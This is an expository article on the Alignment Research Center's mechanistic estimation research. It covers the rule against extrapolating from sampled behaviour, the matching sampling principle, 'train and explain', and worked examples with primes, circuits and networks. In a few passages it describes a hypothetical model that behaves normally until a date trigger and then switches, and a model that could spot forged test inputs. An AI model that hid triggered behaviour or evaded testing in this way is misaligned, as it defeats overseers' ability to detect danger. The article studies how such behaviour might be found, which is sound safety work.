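# Which uses of sampled data a mechanistic estimator may legitimately make

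## Mechanistic estimates and the rule against extrapolating from observed behaviour

A mechanistic estimator is an algorithm that predicts a numerical property of a computation by reasoning from the computation's structure. The usual example is estimating a neural network's average output from its internal parameters, instead of running the network on many inputs and averaging the results. The idea comes mainly from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that wants to predict dangerous behaviour in AI systems before it occurs. ARC contrasts mechanistic estimation with random sampling, but mechanistic work still uses samples at many points. A researcher may run the network on a few particular inputs, look through recorded runs for clues to how it works, or learn from examples what kinds of inputs it will receive. Which of these uses are legitimate depends on a rule against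 extrapolating from observed behaviour, which ARC has never formalised.

### The quantity and its sampling estimate

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and the trained network then maps each input x to an output f(x). In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), one of the simplest designs, each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple function to each result. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. An internal unit's activation is its value on a given input.

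The weights of a network f and the input distribution (how probable each input is) determine the network's average output, μ = E[f(x)], so μ is not random. If the last step of f scores how bad an output is, μ is the average loss, the number that training reduces. If the last step is a detector that returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other, μ is the probability of catastrophe. Computing μ by summing over every input is infeasible for most networks, since even 100 binary inputs allow 2^100 combinations, about 10^30.

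The standard way to estimate μ is to draw N inputs at random, run the network on each, and average the outputs. If a single output has variance σ², the sum of N independent outputs has variance Nσ², and dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N². The mean squared error of the estimate is therefore σ²/N, so cutting the typical error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many runs.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, use this procedure as their baseline. They compare it to approximating a one-dimensional integral by evaluating the curve at random points, which is wasteful when a formula gives the answer. They study MLPs with random weights and Gaussian inputs. For an error tolerance ε, sampling needs about 1/ε² runs at roughly n² operations each, where n is the number of units per layer. Their best algorithm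 uses cumulant propagation, which carries an approximate description of the activations' distribution from layer to layer without running any inputs. It reaches a mean squared error of the same order in about n/ε² operations, n times fewer than sampling. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, a fixed number of layers, and a small tolerance, with ε² of order 1/n² or below. In tests on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithms beat sampling over computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in places by a factor of more than 100. These networks were untrained, however, and training adds structure to the weights that the method does not track.

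### Deduction, induction and the presumption of independence

*Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Gabriel Wu, 2025) distinguishes the two procedures by the kind of inference they use. A deductive estimate starts from structural properties of an expression and derives others from them. An inductive estimate generalises a property observed on a small set of cases to a larger set. Wu pictures a stream with the definition of a circuit at its source, general facts about the circuit downstream, and the circuit's outputs on particular inputs further down. Deduction moves downstream, while induction goes upstream from a few outputs to some unidentified general fact, then back down to outputs that nobody has computed.

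There are inductive and deductive arguments for Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but neither is a proof. The inductive argument is that computers have verified the conjecture up to 4 × 10^18. The deductive argument is that primes are common enough to make an exception very improbable.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, give an example small enough to do by hand. Take the sixth decimal digit of √101, of √102 and so on up to √120, and estimate the sum of the twenty digits. With no reason to favour any digit over another, each counts as 4.5, and the estimate is 90. Now calculate one of them: the sixth decimal of √101 is 5. A deductive estimator replaces a single 4.5 with 5 and returns 90.5. A sampling estimate from the same observation would be 20 × 5 = 100, because it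 takes the one known digit as typical of the nineteen unknown ones. (The true sum is 78.)

The nineteen remaining 4.5s are also assumptions about unseen cases. They are acceptable, while the sampler's assumption is not, because they were the default before anyone looked at a digit, and only an argument about the digits themselves can change them. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) makes the default explicit. Given estimates of two quantities X and Y and no information about how they relate, the estimator takes the average of their product to be the product of their averages, E[XY] = E[X]E[Y].

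Christiano and colleagues' main example is the twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. A random integer up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we assume by default that "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both hold with probability 1/ln²N, which predicts about N/ln²N pairs up to N. But a prime x above 2 is odd, so x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. After corrections for the other small divisors, the estimate is about 30% higher than the original. The same default also predicts N/ln²N pairs for x and x + 1, but it fails completely there because one of any two neighbouring integers is even. In both cases, the reason to revise the estimate is a fact about divisibility. Christiano and colleagues distinguish this from observing many twin primes and inferring that there are probably infinitely many.

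A mechanistic estimate can be wildly wrong, because "mechanistic" describes only how the estimate is derived. Wu estimates the number of valid Sudoku grids by treating all 27 constraints (nine rows, nine columns, nine boxes) as independent, and gets about 0.00003. Filling each box correctly first, and treating only the rows and columns as independent, gives about 15,000. The true number is around 7 × 10^21. Both calculations are deductive, but both leave out most of the ways rows and columns constrain one another.

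### ARC's working rule

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) states the rule that one should never assume an object's unseen input-output behaviour looks like the behaviour already seen. He lists four inferences that the rule forbids.

- A model's loss was low on 100 random inputs, so its average loss is low.
- On 100 samples from the input distribution, the activation of a neuron in layer 6 correlated with that of a neuron in layer 8, so the two correlate in general.
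- The same two neurons correlated on 100 samples from a mechanistically calculated representation of layer 4's activations, so they correlate in general.
- An extremely complicated object, which someone constructed from the model by mechanistic steps, had a certain average on 100 samples, so that is the object's true average.

The phrase "for any object" matters because an estimator that never averaged the model's outputs could still measure every correlation between neurons on sampled inputs and assemble an answer from the measurements. The correlations would then miss whatever the sampled inputs failed to trigger, just as a sampled loss would. Drawing 100 samples from a calculated picture of layer 4 and running them through to layer 8 still treats the layers in between as a black box, although the reasoning up to layer 4 may be entirely deductive. Without the ban on sampling complicated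 derived objects, the rule would be trivial to evade, since the network rewritten in a different notation is itself an object derived from the weights, and sampling it gives the ordinary sampling estimate.

Winer also describes ARC's goal more loosely as breaking a large and alarming object into pieces that are each too simple to hide anything and too independent of one another to combine to produce a bad outcome. Winer suspects this property is much weaker than the rule.

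None of this is a definition, as researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledge. Winer warns that readers will not come away with a complete sense of the concept. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), by Eric Neyman, loosely describes a mechanistic estimator as one that deduces the average from the network's structure and so finds the reason for it, whereas sampling only lets us infer that some reason exists. As a shortcut, Neyman suggests checking whether an algorithm avoids random and pseudorandom sampling, and calls this test simple but not entirely correct.

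Whether an estimator uses randomness can be a misleading guide to whether it extrapolates from observed behaviour. Wu points out that a deterministic pseudorandom generator can replace the random draws in a sampling algorithm. The algorithm then uses no randomness, but it still generalises from tried inputs to untried ones without an explanation. Conversely, Winer allows an estimator to choose at random which parts of a system to examine closely, provided that it does not then assume the unexamined parts are similar.

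In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, Hilton (2025) gives the test as whether the algorithm ever generalised from one example to another without identifying why it should. Hilton says that ARC's researchers can now classify most cases with confidence, but cannot yet state the definition in a form that anyone else could check.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that obeying the rule need not make estimates worse. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for any type of network, there is a mechanistic estimator that is at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation, given a suitable explanation of the particular network. An explanation is a formal description of the network's structure that the estimator takes as an extra input. ARC also calls it advice, and it need not be readable by humans.

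Neyman first states the principle as follows. Let f be a network with weights θ, π an explanation, ε an error tolerance and G the estimator. For every architecture there is a G, and for every θ there is a π whose length is at most proportional to that of θ, such that for every ε:

- G(θ, π, ε) runs in time O(Time(f)/ε²), the cost of running the network on about 1/ε² inputs;
- (G(θ, π, ε) − E[f(x)])² ≤ ε² · Var[f(x)], where the right-hand side is the mean squared error of sampling with N = 1/ε²;
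- G is mechanistic.

The third condition contains the one term that ARC cannot define, but without that condition ordinary sampling would meet the standard, at least on average, and the conjecture would be empty.

This version has a flaw that Neyman points out at once: π could simply contain the answer, and G could copy it. The repaired version gives the network a second input c, a "context", and asks for accuracy on average over random contexts:

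E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[f(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[f(c, x)]].

A short explanation generally has no room for a separate answer to every context, so it has to convey something about how the network works. (A further variant requires that an algorithm can find π while the network trains.)

An explanation of a circuit's structure can correct an estimate of its average output without running the circuit. Suppose a circuit takes three random bits and outputs 1 when "x₁ and x₂" and "x₂ and x₃" both hold. Each half holds with probability 1/4, so the presumption of independence gives 1/16. The true figure is 1/8, because both halves share x₂ and the circuit outputs 1 exactly when all three bits are 1. Neyman expects explanations to correct estimates for much larger computations in the same way. If the default calculation gives an average of 0.5 but the truth is 0.49, and the gap is too large for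 chance, then something in the structure must produce it. About 10,000 samples would reveal the gap, but we would need the right explanation to know its cause.

Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, makes the bolder conjecture in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that on every problem, mechanistic estimates improve faster than those from the best empirical method as the computing budget grows. The proofs so far cover special cases such as the random MLPs, which are very different from trained language models.

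### What a random sample guarantees, and what it leaves out

Winer's first prohibition will seem strange to a statistician, because low loss on random inputs is good evidence of low average loss. If every output lies between 0 and 1 and the inputs are drawn independently from the input distribution, then by Hoeffding's inequality the chance that the sample average misses μ by t or more is at most 2·exp(−2Nt²). With N = 10,000, the sample average is therefore within about 0.014 of μ at 95% confidence, whatever the network computes and however many weights it has. The test inputs are drawn only after training has fixed the weights, so the network cannot have been trained to do well on those inputs alone.

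Mechanistic estimates usually have no comparable guarantee. Wu grants that inductive arguments are often more convincing than deductive ones, especially when they come with a provable probabilistic guarantee, and that deductive estimates often lack provable error bounds. The objection is therefore right about averages. The case for ARC's rule rests on what the guarantee does not cover, since the rule makes little sense as a warning that sampled averages are inaccurate.

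A margin of 0.014 is small for an average loss but enormous for the probability of a rare catastrophe. If a network fails disastrously on one input in a million, about 99 in 100 tests of 10,000 random inputs will show no failures. At 95% confidence, zero failures in 10,000 trials excludes only failure rates above about 300 in a million. The guarantee also depends on the outputs having a known bound. If the one-in-a-million failure carries a loss of a million, it adds 1 to the average loss, and about 99 in 100 tests will still miss it.

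The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) calls sampling with N samples essentially useless for estimating probabilities significantly below 1/N. On random networks, the paper's algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30%, using a similar amount of compute.

Importance sampling narrows this gap, however, by drawing inputs from a distribution that favours the rare event and then reweighting the results to compensate. Hilton describes experiments on small language models of one to four layers, which estimated probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000 with a budget of about 100,000 runs. Importance sampling did best, followed by ARC's most successful method using the models' internal activations, which beat plain sampling. On present evidence, the rarity of an event is not enough reason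 to prefer mechanistic methods, at least for trained networks.

Changes in the input distribution are a harder problem for sampling, because its guarantee holds only for the distribution the samples came from. Hilton's example is a model that infers the current year from its inputs, behaves normally if the year is before 2032, and otherwise does something completely different. Samples from today's inputs give an accurate average for those inputs but no warning of the switch. Testers could forge newspaper articles from 2032, but a capable model might detect the inconsistencies, and in some cryptographic constructions it is infeasible to find a triggering input. The hope is that methods that look inside the model can find the branch in its structure even when nobody can construct an input that triggers it.

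Both gaps exist because observed behaviour doesn't show why the model behaves as it does. Christiano notes in *Returning to ARC* that one can measure how often the language model GPT-5.6 solves random mathematics problems, but nobody can predict that rate by analysing how the model works. Without such an analysis, nobody can tell which changes to its inputs would make it stop working. A mechanistic account of why the model succeeds would show what its success depends on, and one could then ask what happens when that condition no longer holds.

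Adding sampled averages to a mechanistic estimate, even where they help, also brings in the gaps in the sampling. If one component of the estimate is extrapolated from 100 runs, that component can miss a failure that none of those runs triggered, however careful the rest of the analysis is. The rule therefore also applies to neurons and derived objects, and it matters exactly how a calculation uses a sample.

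Whether a use of samples is legitimate depends on what the samples are evidence about (the network's behaviour, its structure, or the world that supplies its inputs) and on what the final estimate assumes about unexamined cases. A plain sampling estimate uses samples as evidence about the network's behaviour and assumes, with no structural reason, that untried inputs behave on average like the tried ones. ARC forbids this extrapolation. In the square-root example, the calculated digit is evidence only about itself, and the other nineteen keep their previous values.

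## Running the network on chosen inputs and counting only those inputs

A mechanistic estimator may run the network. Running f on an input x calculates f(x) from the weights, which is a deductive proof of that single output. The rule against extrapolation only restricts using such runs to draw conclusions about inputs that have not been run.

Suppose the possible inputs are all strings of n bits, each equally likely. Before any run, the estimator gives every input x a default guess d(x) for its output. Once it has run the network on a set A of distinct inputs, its estimate of the average output is

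(1/2^n) · [ Σ f(x) over the inputs in A + Σ d(x) over all the others ].

Each run replaces one default with a known value, which changes the estimate by (f(x) − d(x))/2^n. In the square-root example of Christiano and colleagues, the second digit (a 4) moves the estimate from 90.5 back to 90, and after all twenty digits the estimate is exact. If some inputs are more likely than others, the difference is weighted by the probability of the input instead of by 1/2^n. For example, if 3% of the messages to a deterministic chatbot are just the word "hello", one run on that word determines exactly what those messages contribute to the average.

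### A hundred 1s and an estimate near zero

In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman gives an example that makes the procedure look perverse. A simple argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, and there is no other information about the network's structure. The estimator runs the network on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling estimate would now be 1, but the mechanistic estimate should be 100/2^n for n-bit inputs, or about 8 × 10^-29 when n is 100.

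A hundred 1s in a row is strong evidence that the default missed something, since the probability would be about 10^-30 if each output were +1 or −1 with equal probability. Neyman does not deny that the network may well output 1 everywhere. If it does, ARC believes there is a short explanation of why, and an estimator given that explanation can return 1. Without it, the estimator has no reason based on the network's structure to generalize from the hundred inputs to the rest.

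Christiano and colleagues compare such an estimator to a proof checker, which rejects a true statement if the proof is missing. The estimator incorporates the arguments that someone supplies, and its output is only as sophisticated as those arguments. They contrast it with a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by giving more weight to forecasting methods that have done well so far. A logical inductor could learn by induction from a run of 1s that the next output will probably be 1, but they want an estimator that reasons deductively.

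So 100/2^n is a poor guess at the average, and the sampler's answer is a better one. It measures the part of the average that the runs have established, and if the outputs cannot be negative, it is also a proven lower bound. A researcher may still take the hundred 1s as a reason to look for the missing explanation, provided they don't treat the 1s as typical when computing the estimate.

This insensitivity to sampled runs is more attractive when the runs turn up nothing bad. Suppose the network's last step is a catastrophe detector, and the default estimate of the catastrophe rate is one in a thousand. After a hundred runs without a catastrophe, the sampling estimate is 0, while the mechanistic estimate has barely fallen, by 0.1/2^n. A network therefore can't get a low estimate just by avoiding catastrophes on the inputs that testers happen to try. The drawback is that a harmless network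 also keeps its high estimate until someone explains why it is harmless.

### Choosing inputs at random

Winer works through a purely arithmetical example. The Liouville function λ(i) is +1 if the whole number i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For instance, 10 = 2 × 5 gives +1, and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 gives −1. The quantity to estimate is the average of λ over the numbers up to 2^30, about 1.07 billion:

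S = (1/2^30) · Σ λ(i), for i from 1 to 2^30.

The proportion of numbers with an even count of prime factors is then (1 + S)/2.

The sampling method draws m numbers at random, factorises them and returns (1/m) · Σ λ(i) over the draws. The mechanistic method assumes by default that λ is +1 about half the time and that its values at different numbers are "subjectively" uncorrelated. λ is not random, so by "subjectively" Winer means according to the best guess of a smart gambler with limited computing power, who would put 50% on the trillionth digit of π being even. The starting estimate of S is therefore 0. After evaluating λ at m different numbers, the mechanistic estimator returns (1/2^30) · Σ λ(i) over those numbers, dividing by 2^30 where the sampler divides by m.

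The number i = 2^30 − 1 equals 3 × 3 × 7 × 11 × 31 × 151 × 331. It has seven prime factors, so λ(i) = −1, and checking it moves the mechanistic estimate of S by −1/2^30, or roughly one part in a billion. (Winer's text gives half that figure, which is the effect on the proportion (1 + S)/2.) If someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 520 values of +1 and 480 of −1, the sampling estimate is 40/1,000 = 0.04, while the mechanistic estimate is 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004.

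If the values of λ behave like fair coin flips, the mechanistic answer, a default guess of 0, is much more accurate than sampling. The sum of 2^30 fair ±1 flips is typically around √(2^30) = 32,768 in size, so S is about 0.00003 in size, and the guess is off by that amount. A sample of 1,000 has a typical error of 1/√1,000, or about 0.03, which is a thousand times larger. Sampling with repeats allowed would need about a billion draws to match the accuracy of the default guess, which took no runs.

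Winer leaves open how to choose the m numbers, which could be 1 to m or m numbers drawn at random. The sampler can't choose freely, because its estimate depends on the draws being representative. If a tester picks a hundred inputs because they look likely to cause trouble, their average is weak evidence about the overall average, but a mechanistic estimate can still include each input at its own small weight.

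When the defaults are right, choosing inputs at random is no more accurate than choosing them in any other way without knowing the answers. Random choice can help when the defaults are wrong. Suppose a sequence is −1 at every odd number and +1 at every even one. Its average is 0, so the starting estimate is correct. An estimator that checks all the even numbers finds half a billion values of +1, leaves the odd numbers at their default of 0, and returns 1/2. The checks were accurate but made the estimate worse, because the chosen inputs lined up with a pattern that the default did not reflect. A random half of the numbers would contain nearly as many +1s as −1s, so the estimate would stay close to 0.

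### What the Riemann hypothesis says about the default

Winer notes that mathematicians have proved the first default for λ, that its values average out to zero. This is equivalent to the prime number theorem, which describes how thinly the primes are spread among large numbers. Winer describes the second default, independence, as unproven but a consequence of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of primes.

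On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

What follows for λ is narrower than independence. The hypothesis is equivalent to a bound on the running total: for every δ > 0, however small, there is a constant C such that

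|λ(1) + λ(2) + … + λ(N)| ≤ C · N^(1/2 + δ) for every N.

The total therefore grows hardly faster than √N, the rate coin flips would give, and the average shrinks almost as fast as 1/√N. Because C is unspecified, this does not give a numerical error bar at N = 2^30. A small total also does not imply that the individual values are unrelated. For example, the alternating sequence's total never exceeds 1 in size, but any one of its values determines all the others.

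The Chowla conjecture is much closer to a claim of independence. *Mathematicians Outwit Hidden Number Conspiracy* (Quanta Magazine, 2022) describes it as the prediction that whether a number has an even or odd count of prime factors does not affect whether its neighbours do. By January 2022 mathematicians had proved only weaker versions, including a "logarithmic" one by Terence Tao and a later, stronger one by Harald Helfgott and Maksym Radziwiłł.

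Full independence is simply false. Doubling a number adds exactly one prime factor, so λ(2i) = −λ(i) for every i.

Winer's estimator does not need full independence. Its error is the sum of the unchecked values divided by 2^30. If the checked numbers are 1 to m, the unchecked sum is the difference between two running totals, and the Riemann hypothesis bounds both. If the checked numbers are a random set, their sum typically differs from its proportional share of the full total by about √m or less, so the unchecked sum is not much larger than the square root of the number of inputs. For either choice, the error shrinks almost as fast as it would for coin flips. The theorem does not assure this for a set of inputs that happens to match some pattern in λ.

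### When one run settles many inputs

The doubling identity is also a reason to count a single observation more than once. An estimator that checks λ(3) = −1 can infer that λ(6) = +1, λ(12) = −1, λ(24) = +1 and so on. It has not factorised these larger numbers, but it has a structural reason for each value. Other values need no check because they cancel in the sum. If i is an odd number between 2^28 and 2^29, both i and 2i lie in the range but 4i does not, so λ(i) + λ(2i) = 0 whatever λ(i) is.

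Neyman gives a similar example for circuits. A circuit takes 100 input bits and returns 0 or 1, and we know from an explanation that only the first 10 bits affect the output, perhaps because the circuit ignores the other 90 or because their effects cancel for some complicated reason. One run then gives the output for all 2^90 (about 10^27) inputs that share the same first 10 bits. The exact average over all 2^100 inputs therefore takes only 2^10 = 1,024 runs, one for each setting of the first 10 bits.

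Now suppose the computing budget allows only 512 runs. Neyman would have the estimator check 512 cases and count the rest as 50/50, and estimates that this mechanistic method and sampling both have an expected squared error on the order of 1/512, with the mechanistic method's somewhat lower. We can derive the exact figures by treating the 1,024 outputs as independent fair coin flips, each with variance 1/4. Let K be the number of cases and m the number of runs.

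- For the mechanistic estimate, only the K − m unchecked cases contribute any error. Each has variance 1/4 and weight 1/K, so the expected squared error is (K − m)/(4K²). With K = 1,024 and m = 512, this is about 1.2 × 10^-4.
- A sampler that never repeats a case gives each checked output a weight of 1/m, although its true weight in the average is 1/K. This overweighting adds to the error from the unchecked cases, and the total comes to (K − m)/(4Km), about 2.4 × 10^-4.
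- A sampler that may repeat cases has an expected squared error of almost exactly 1/(4m), about 4.9 × 10^-4. Ordinary sampling of 100-bit inputs is of this type, because two different inputs can share their first ten bits. In 512 draws it reaches only about 403 distinct cases.

The same formulas give the expected squared error for other budgets.

| Runs | Mechanistic estimate | Sampling without repeats | Sampling with repeats |
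|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 × 10^-4 | no estimate | no estimate |
| 64 | 2.3 × 10^-4 | 3.7 × 10^-3 | 3.9 × 10^-3 |
| 512 | 1.2 × 10^-4 | 2.4 × 10^-4 | 4.9 × 10^-4 |
| 1,024 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 × 10^-4 |

With no runs, the default is as accurate as a sampler that has checked 512 distinct cases. The mechanistic estimator's early advantage therefore comes from the default, and the runs improve its accuracy slowly. At 64 runs, its squared error is about a sixteenth of the sampler's. By 512 runs, it is half the sampler's, or a quarter if the sampler repeats cases. This fits Neyman's expectation that at some budgets a mechanistic estimator will do only slightly better than sampling.

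### When the default is wrong

The comparison assumed that the unchecked outputs were fair coin flips, but an estimator's default can be wrong. For example, a circuit with 100 input bits might have a true average of 0.49, while the estimator defaults to 0.5 and has no explanation of the difference. The estimator then has to treat all 2^100 inputs as separate cases, so 10,000 runs can move its estimate by at most 4 × 10^-27, and its squared error stays at 10^-4.

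With 10,000 runs, a sampled average has a typical error of 0.005, so sampling can detect a gap of 0.01, which is about two standard errors. The expected squared error is 2.5 × 10^-5, a quarter of the mechanistic estimator's, and it keeps falling as runs are added. Below about 2,500 runs, the wrong default is still more accurate because the sampling noise is larger than the default's bias. Above that, the estimator that does not extrapolate is less accurate, and more runs will not change that.

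ARC replies that a gap like this must have a cause. If the 2^100 outputs were independent fair coin flips, their average would typically differ from 0.5 by about 4 × 10^-16. A gap of 0.01 is more than 20 trillion times larger, so independence must fail somewhere in the circuit, and an explanation could show where. Neyman describes two kinds of structure that might be responsible. In one, different parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, as the two halves of the three-bit circuit did.

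Alternatively, only ten of the bits may matter, which leaves 1,024 separate cases. The average of 1,024 fair coin flips typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.016, so a result of 0.49 is unremarkable, though it would be almost impossible by chance among 2^100 separate cases. Here the explanation includes only the number of cases, not the value 0.49, and the estimator finds the remaining discrepancy by running all 1,024.

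The reply relies on what Christiano and colleagues call the no-coincidence principle, taken from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, which says that if an apparently outrageous coincidence occurs in mathematics, there is a reason for it. This is a conjecture about what explanations exist. Winer says that ARC does not necessarily expect anyone to prove the independence assumption for λ. The claim is that if the assumption is false, some heuristic argument would show how it fails, and the estimator could take that argument as advice. Until someone finds that argument, 10,000 samples give a better estimate of the circuit's average than the estimator does.

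There is also a kind of bias that the circuit's structure does not explain. Neyman imagines a training procedure that tries many random settings of the weights and keeps one with an unusually high average output. If each setting produces 1,024 independent fair outputs and the procedure tries a million settings, the highest average will be nearly five standard deviations above 0.5, at about 0.58. An estimator that checks a random 512 of the chosen setting's cases and assumes the rest average 0.5 will typically be off by 0.04, against about 0.02 for ordinary sampling with the same number of runs.

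The search that selected the winning circuit caused the excess, so nothing inside the circuit accounts for it. Neyman would let the explanation include the claim that the weights are unlucky and have the estimator accept this claim, which it cannot check quickly. The alternative is to require explanations that the estimator can verify and to allow it more computation, by a factor of the number of parameters. Neyman likes this version less, partly because the extra computation would probably be impractical. However, an algorithm that tracked the search as it ran would have the information that the weights were unlucky and could pass it on.

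## Using training data and observed runs to find an explanation

Someone has to find an explanation before an estimator can use it, and samples can help them find it even where the rule bars samples from the estimate itself. Similarly, mathematicians often notice a pattern by computing examples, then prove it with an argument that doesn't use them, and starting from examples doesn't make the proof any weaker.

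In the Game of Life, for example, cells on a grid switch on and off by a fixed rule. Anyone who runs it from random starting grids will eventually notice the glider, a group of five switched-on cells that reappears every four steps, shifted one cell diagonally. The runs serve only to find the glider, because applying the rule to its cells for four steps proves that it moves this way across any empty stretch of any grid. An estimator can then use the glider's motion to work out how distant cells influence one another, without assuming that untried grids resemble the observed ones.

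### Train and explain

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a version of the matching sampling principle, called "train and explain", in which one algorithm finds an explanation and another uses it. ARC's Neyman describes it in three steps.

1. A training algorithm T takes a random seed s and returns the network's weights θ. The seed is a string of random bits that fixes the starting weights and the choice of training data at every step.
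2. An explaining algorithm E takes the same seed and returns an explanation π. Its running time may be at most a constant multiple of T's.
3. The estimator G receives θ, π, a context c and an error tolerance ε, and returns a guess at the network's average output in that context.

For each architecture there must be one G, and for every T there must be an E, such that for every ε, G meets the principle's usual conditions on running time, accuracy and being mechanistic. The only change is that the accuracy condition averages over training seeds as well as contexts.

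With the seed and that much time, E can replay the training run, including each batch of data and all the intermediate weights. Neyman describes E as running in parallel with T, building the explanation as T builds structure in the weights. If E takes as long as T, the total computation doubles, which Neyman considers a small increase to avoid catastrophe.

The requirement to be mechanistic appears only among the conditions on G. Neyman does not discuss whether E may run the network on samples, but nothing in the statement forbids it. Read literally, ARC's rule restricts how the estimate is computed from the weights and explanation, but not how the explanation is found.

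Whether E can keep up with T is a separate, uncertain question. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives an earlier argument that it can. A random search for a k-bit model needs about 2^k attempts, so a random search for an explanation of k bits or fewer takes no longer. If training instead improves the model by small random changes, then at each step the change that updates the explanation must be no larger than the change to the model. Gliders in the Game of Life are a difficulty for this argument. The game's rules take perhaps 200 bits, but some correlation might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells, so an explanation can be larger than the thing it explains. ARC answered that gliders matter only because they often arise by chance, so a search that runs random grids will find them about as fast as they appear.

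Christiano now hopes to find explanations by gradient descent, the method also used to train the networks. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives less than even odds that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) cannot yet explain even the simplest trained networks. Its *AlgZoo* collects such networks, each with fewer than 1,500 parameters and trained on a task such as locating the second-largest number in a sequence. Christiano says explaining them would be a huge milestone.

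### Tensors for a two-layer network

The most concrete case of train and explain is a network with one very wide hidden layer. The first-layer weights are random, gradient descent trains only the second layer, and G must estimate the average output over Gaussian inputs. Cumulant propagation works on random networks because low-order statistics dominate. Neyman does not expect it to work here, because worst-case second-layer weights can make the high-order statistics the largest.

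ARC's alternative approximates z(x), the weighted sum that enters the output unit, by a polynomial in the inputs. The polynomial's coefficients determine the cumulants of z (its mean, variance and higher-order analogues), and those give the average output. The coefficients of the degree-d terms form a d-dimensional array, or tensor, and π consists of these tensors.

Suppose a network has two independent standard Gaussian inputs, x₁ and x₂, and z = 3 + 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₁x₂. The mean of z is 3 and its variance is 2² + 2² + 1² = 9. If the output unit squares z, the average output is 9 + 3² = 18, which we can calculate without running the network. The third cumulant, which measures skew, involves products of coefficients of different degrees, and here it is 6 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 24. In a realistic network, the sum of such products has infinitely many terms. When Neyman wrote in 2025, ARC could approximate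 this sum by brute force if the hidden layer was far larger than the input, and was still looking for a faster method for the other cases.

π has room for all the tensors G needs as long as 1/ε² is smaller than the number of hidden units. Neyman believes that E can learn them in parallel with gradient descent, but does not give the procedure.

How E gets the coefficients matters, however. They are fixed functions of the two layers' weights, so E could calculate them by formula, and doing this during training would only move work out of G's budget. E could also run the network on many inputs and fit a polynomial to the outputs, but the coefficients would then miss any behaviour that didn't appear on those inputs. G would do the same arithmetic in both cases, so we can't tell by inspecting G alone whether the final estimate extrapolates from observed behaviour.

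### Putting the answer in the explanation

If E is limited only by its running time, it can run the network N times, average the outputs and write the result into π. G then copies the number, so E and G together are doing ordinary sampling.

ARC addresses the general problem of answers hidden in explanations by choosing the context at random and limiting the explanation's length. Christiano's remarks on chess programs suggest a concrete version. Let c be a chess position, let x be the random choices during play, and let f(c, x) be 1 if the program wins. G must estimate the program's chance of winning from a randomly chosen position. There are more than 10^40 legal positions, so a trillion stored win rates would cover less than one position in 10^28.

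Neyman limits π to roughly the size of θ for two reasons. E has to learn π during training, so updating π should be about as fast as updating θ. Neyman also argues that an object with far more non-redundant structure than its own size would be an outrageous coincidence. G has to be accurate only on random contexts, because c might encode a program for the network to run. Since π cannot depend on c, to be accurate on every c, G would have to estimate the average output of arbitrary programs with no explanation of them.

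Christiano adds a qualification in a 2026 reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), a critique by former ARC researcher David Matolcsi. For a structured network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for one explanation with about a trillion parameters that helps with typical questions about the network. If someone picks a very specific question that takes n bits to state, G may need another n bits of advice.

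E must produce π without knowing ε, and G must then meet the standard for every ε, which makes it harder for E to succeed by storing a sampled answer in π. An answer averaged over N runs has a mean squared error of σ²/N, so it meets the standard only while 1/ε² is at most N. But this protection doesn't help someone who wants a single estimate at a fixed tolerance. If training uses as much compute as 10^12 runs of the network, E has enough compute to produce a sampled average whose typical error is a millionth of the output's standard deviation.

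The tensor example doesn't test the repair. Neyman lists the random first-layer weights as the context, but the tensors depend on those weights, so π describes only one context.

### Sampled tables and imitators

ARC does not say whether random contexts also stop E from passing on a table of sampled averages. Often they do, because the table is too long. But if c has only 20 bits there are about a million contexts, and an explanation the size of a billion-parameter network has ample room for a sampled average for each. (Neyman's statement of train and explain does not repeat the limit on length. It presumably still applies, since Neyman calls the original principle a special case.)

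A very short table can also do well if the averages hardly differ between contexts. Suppose the output variance within a context is 1/4 and the context averages have a standard deviation of 0.005. If E supplies only an accurately sampled overall average and G returns it for every context, the mean squared error is 0.005², or 0.000025. The standard allows an error of ε²/4, so this single number competes with sampling at any budget up to 10,000 runs per context, even though it contains no information about how the network works.

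A second network is harder to exclude than a table. If E trains it to reproduce f(c, x), G gains little, because G still has to average an opaque network over x, and sampling the copy falls under Winer's ban on sampling derived objects. But E could train a network h to predict the average directly. Chess engines already use such networks. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing itself, has one that predicts the result from a given position. It learns from the results of individual games, and the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average result from that position.

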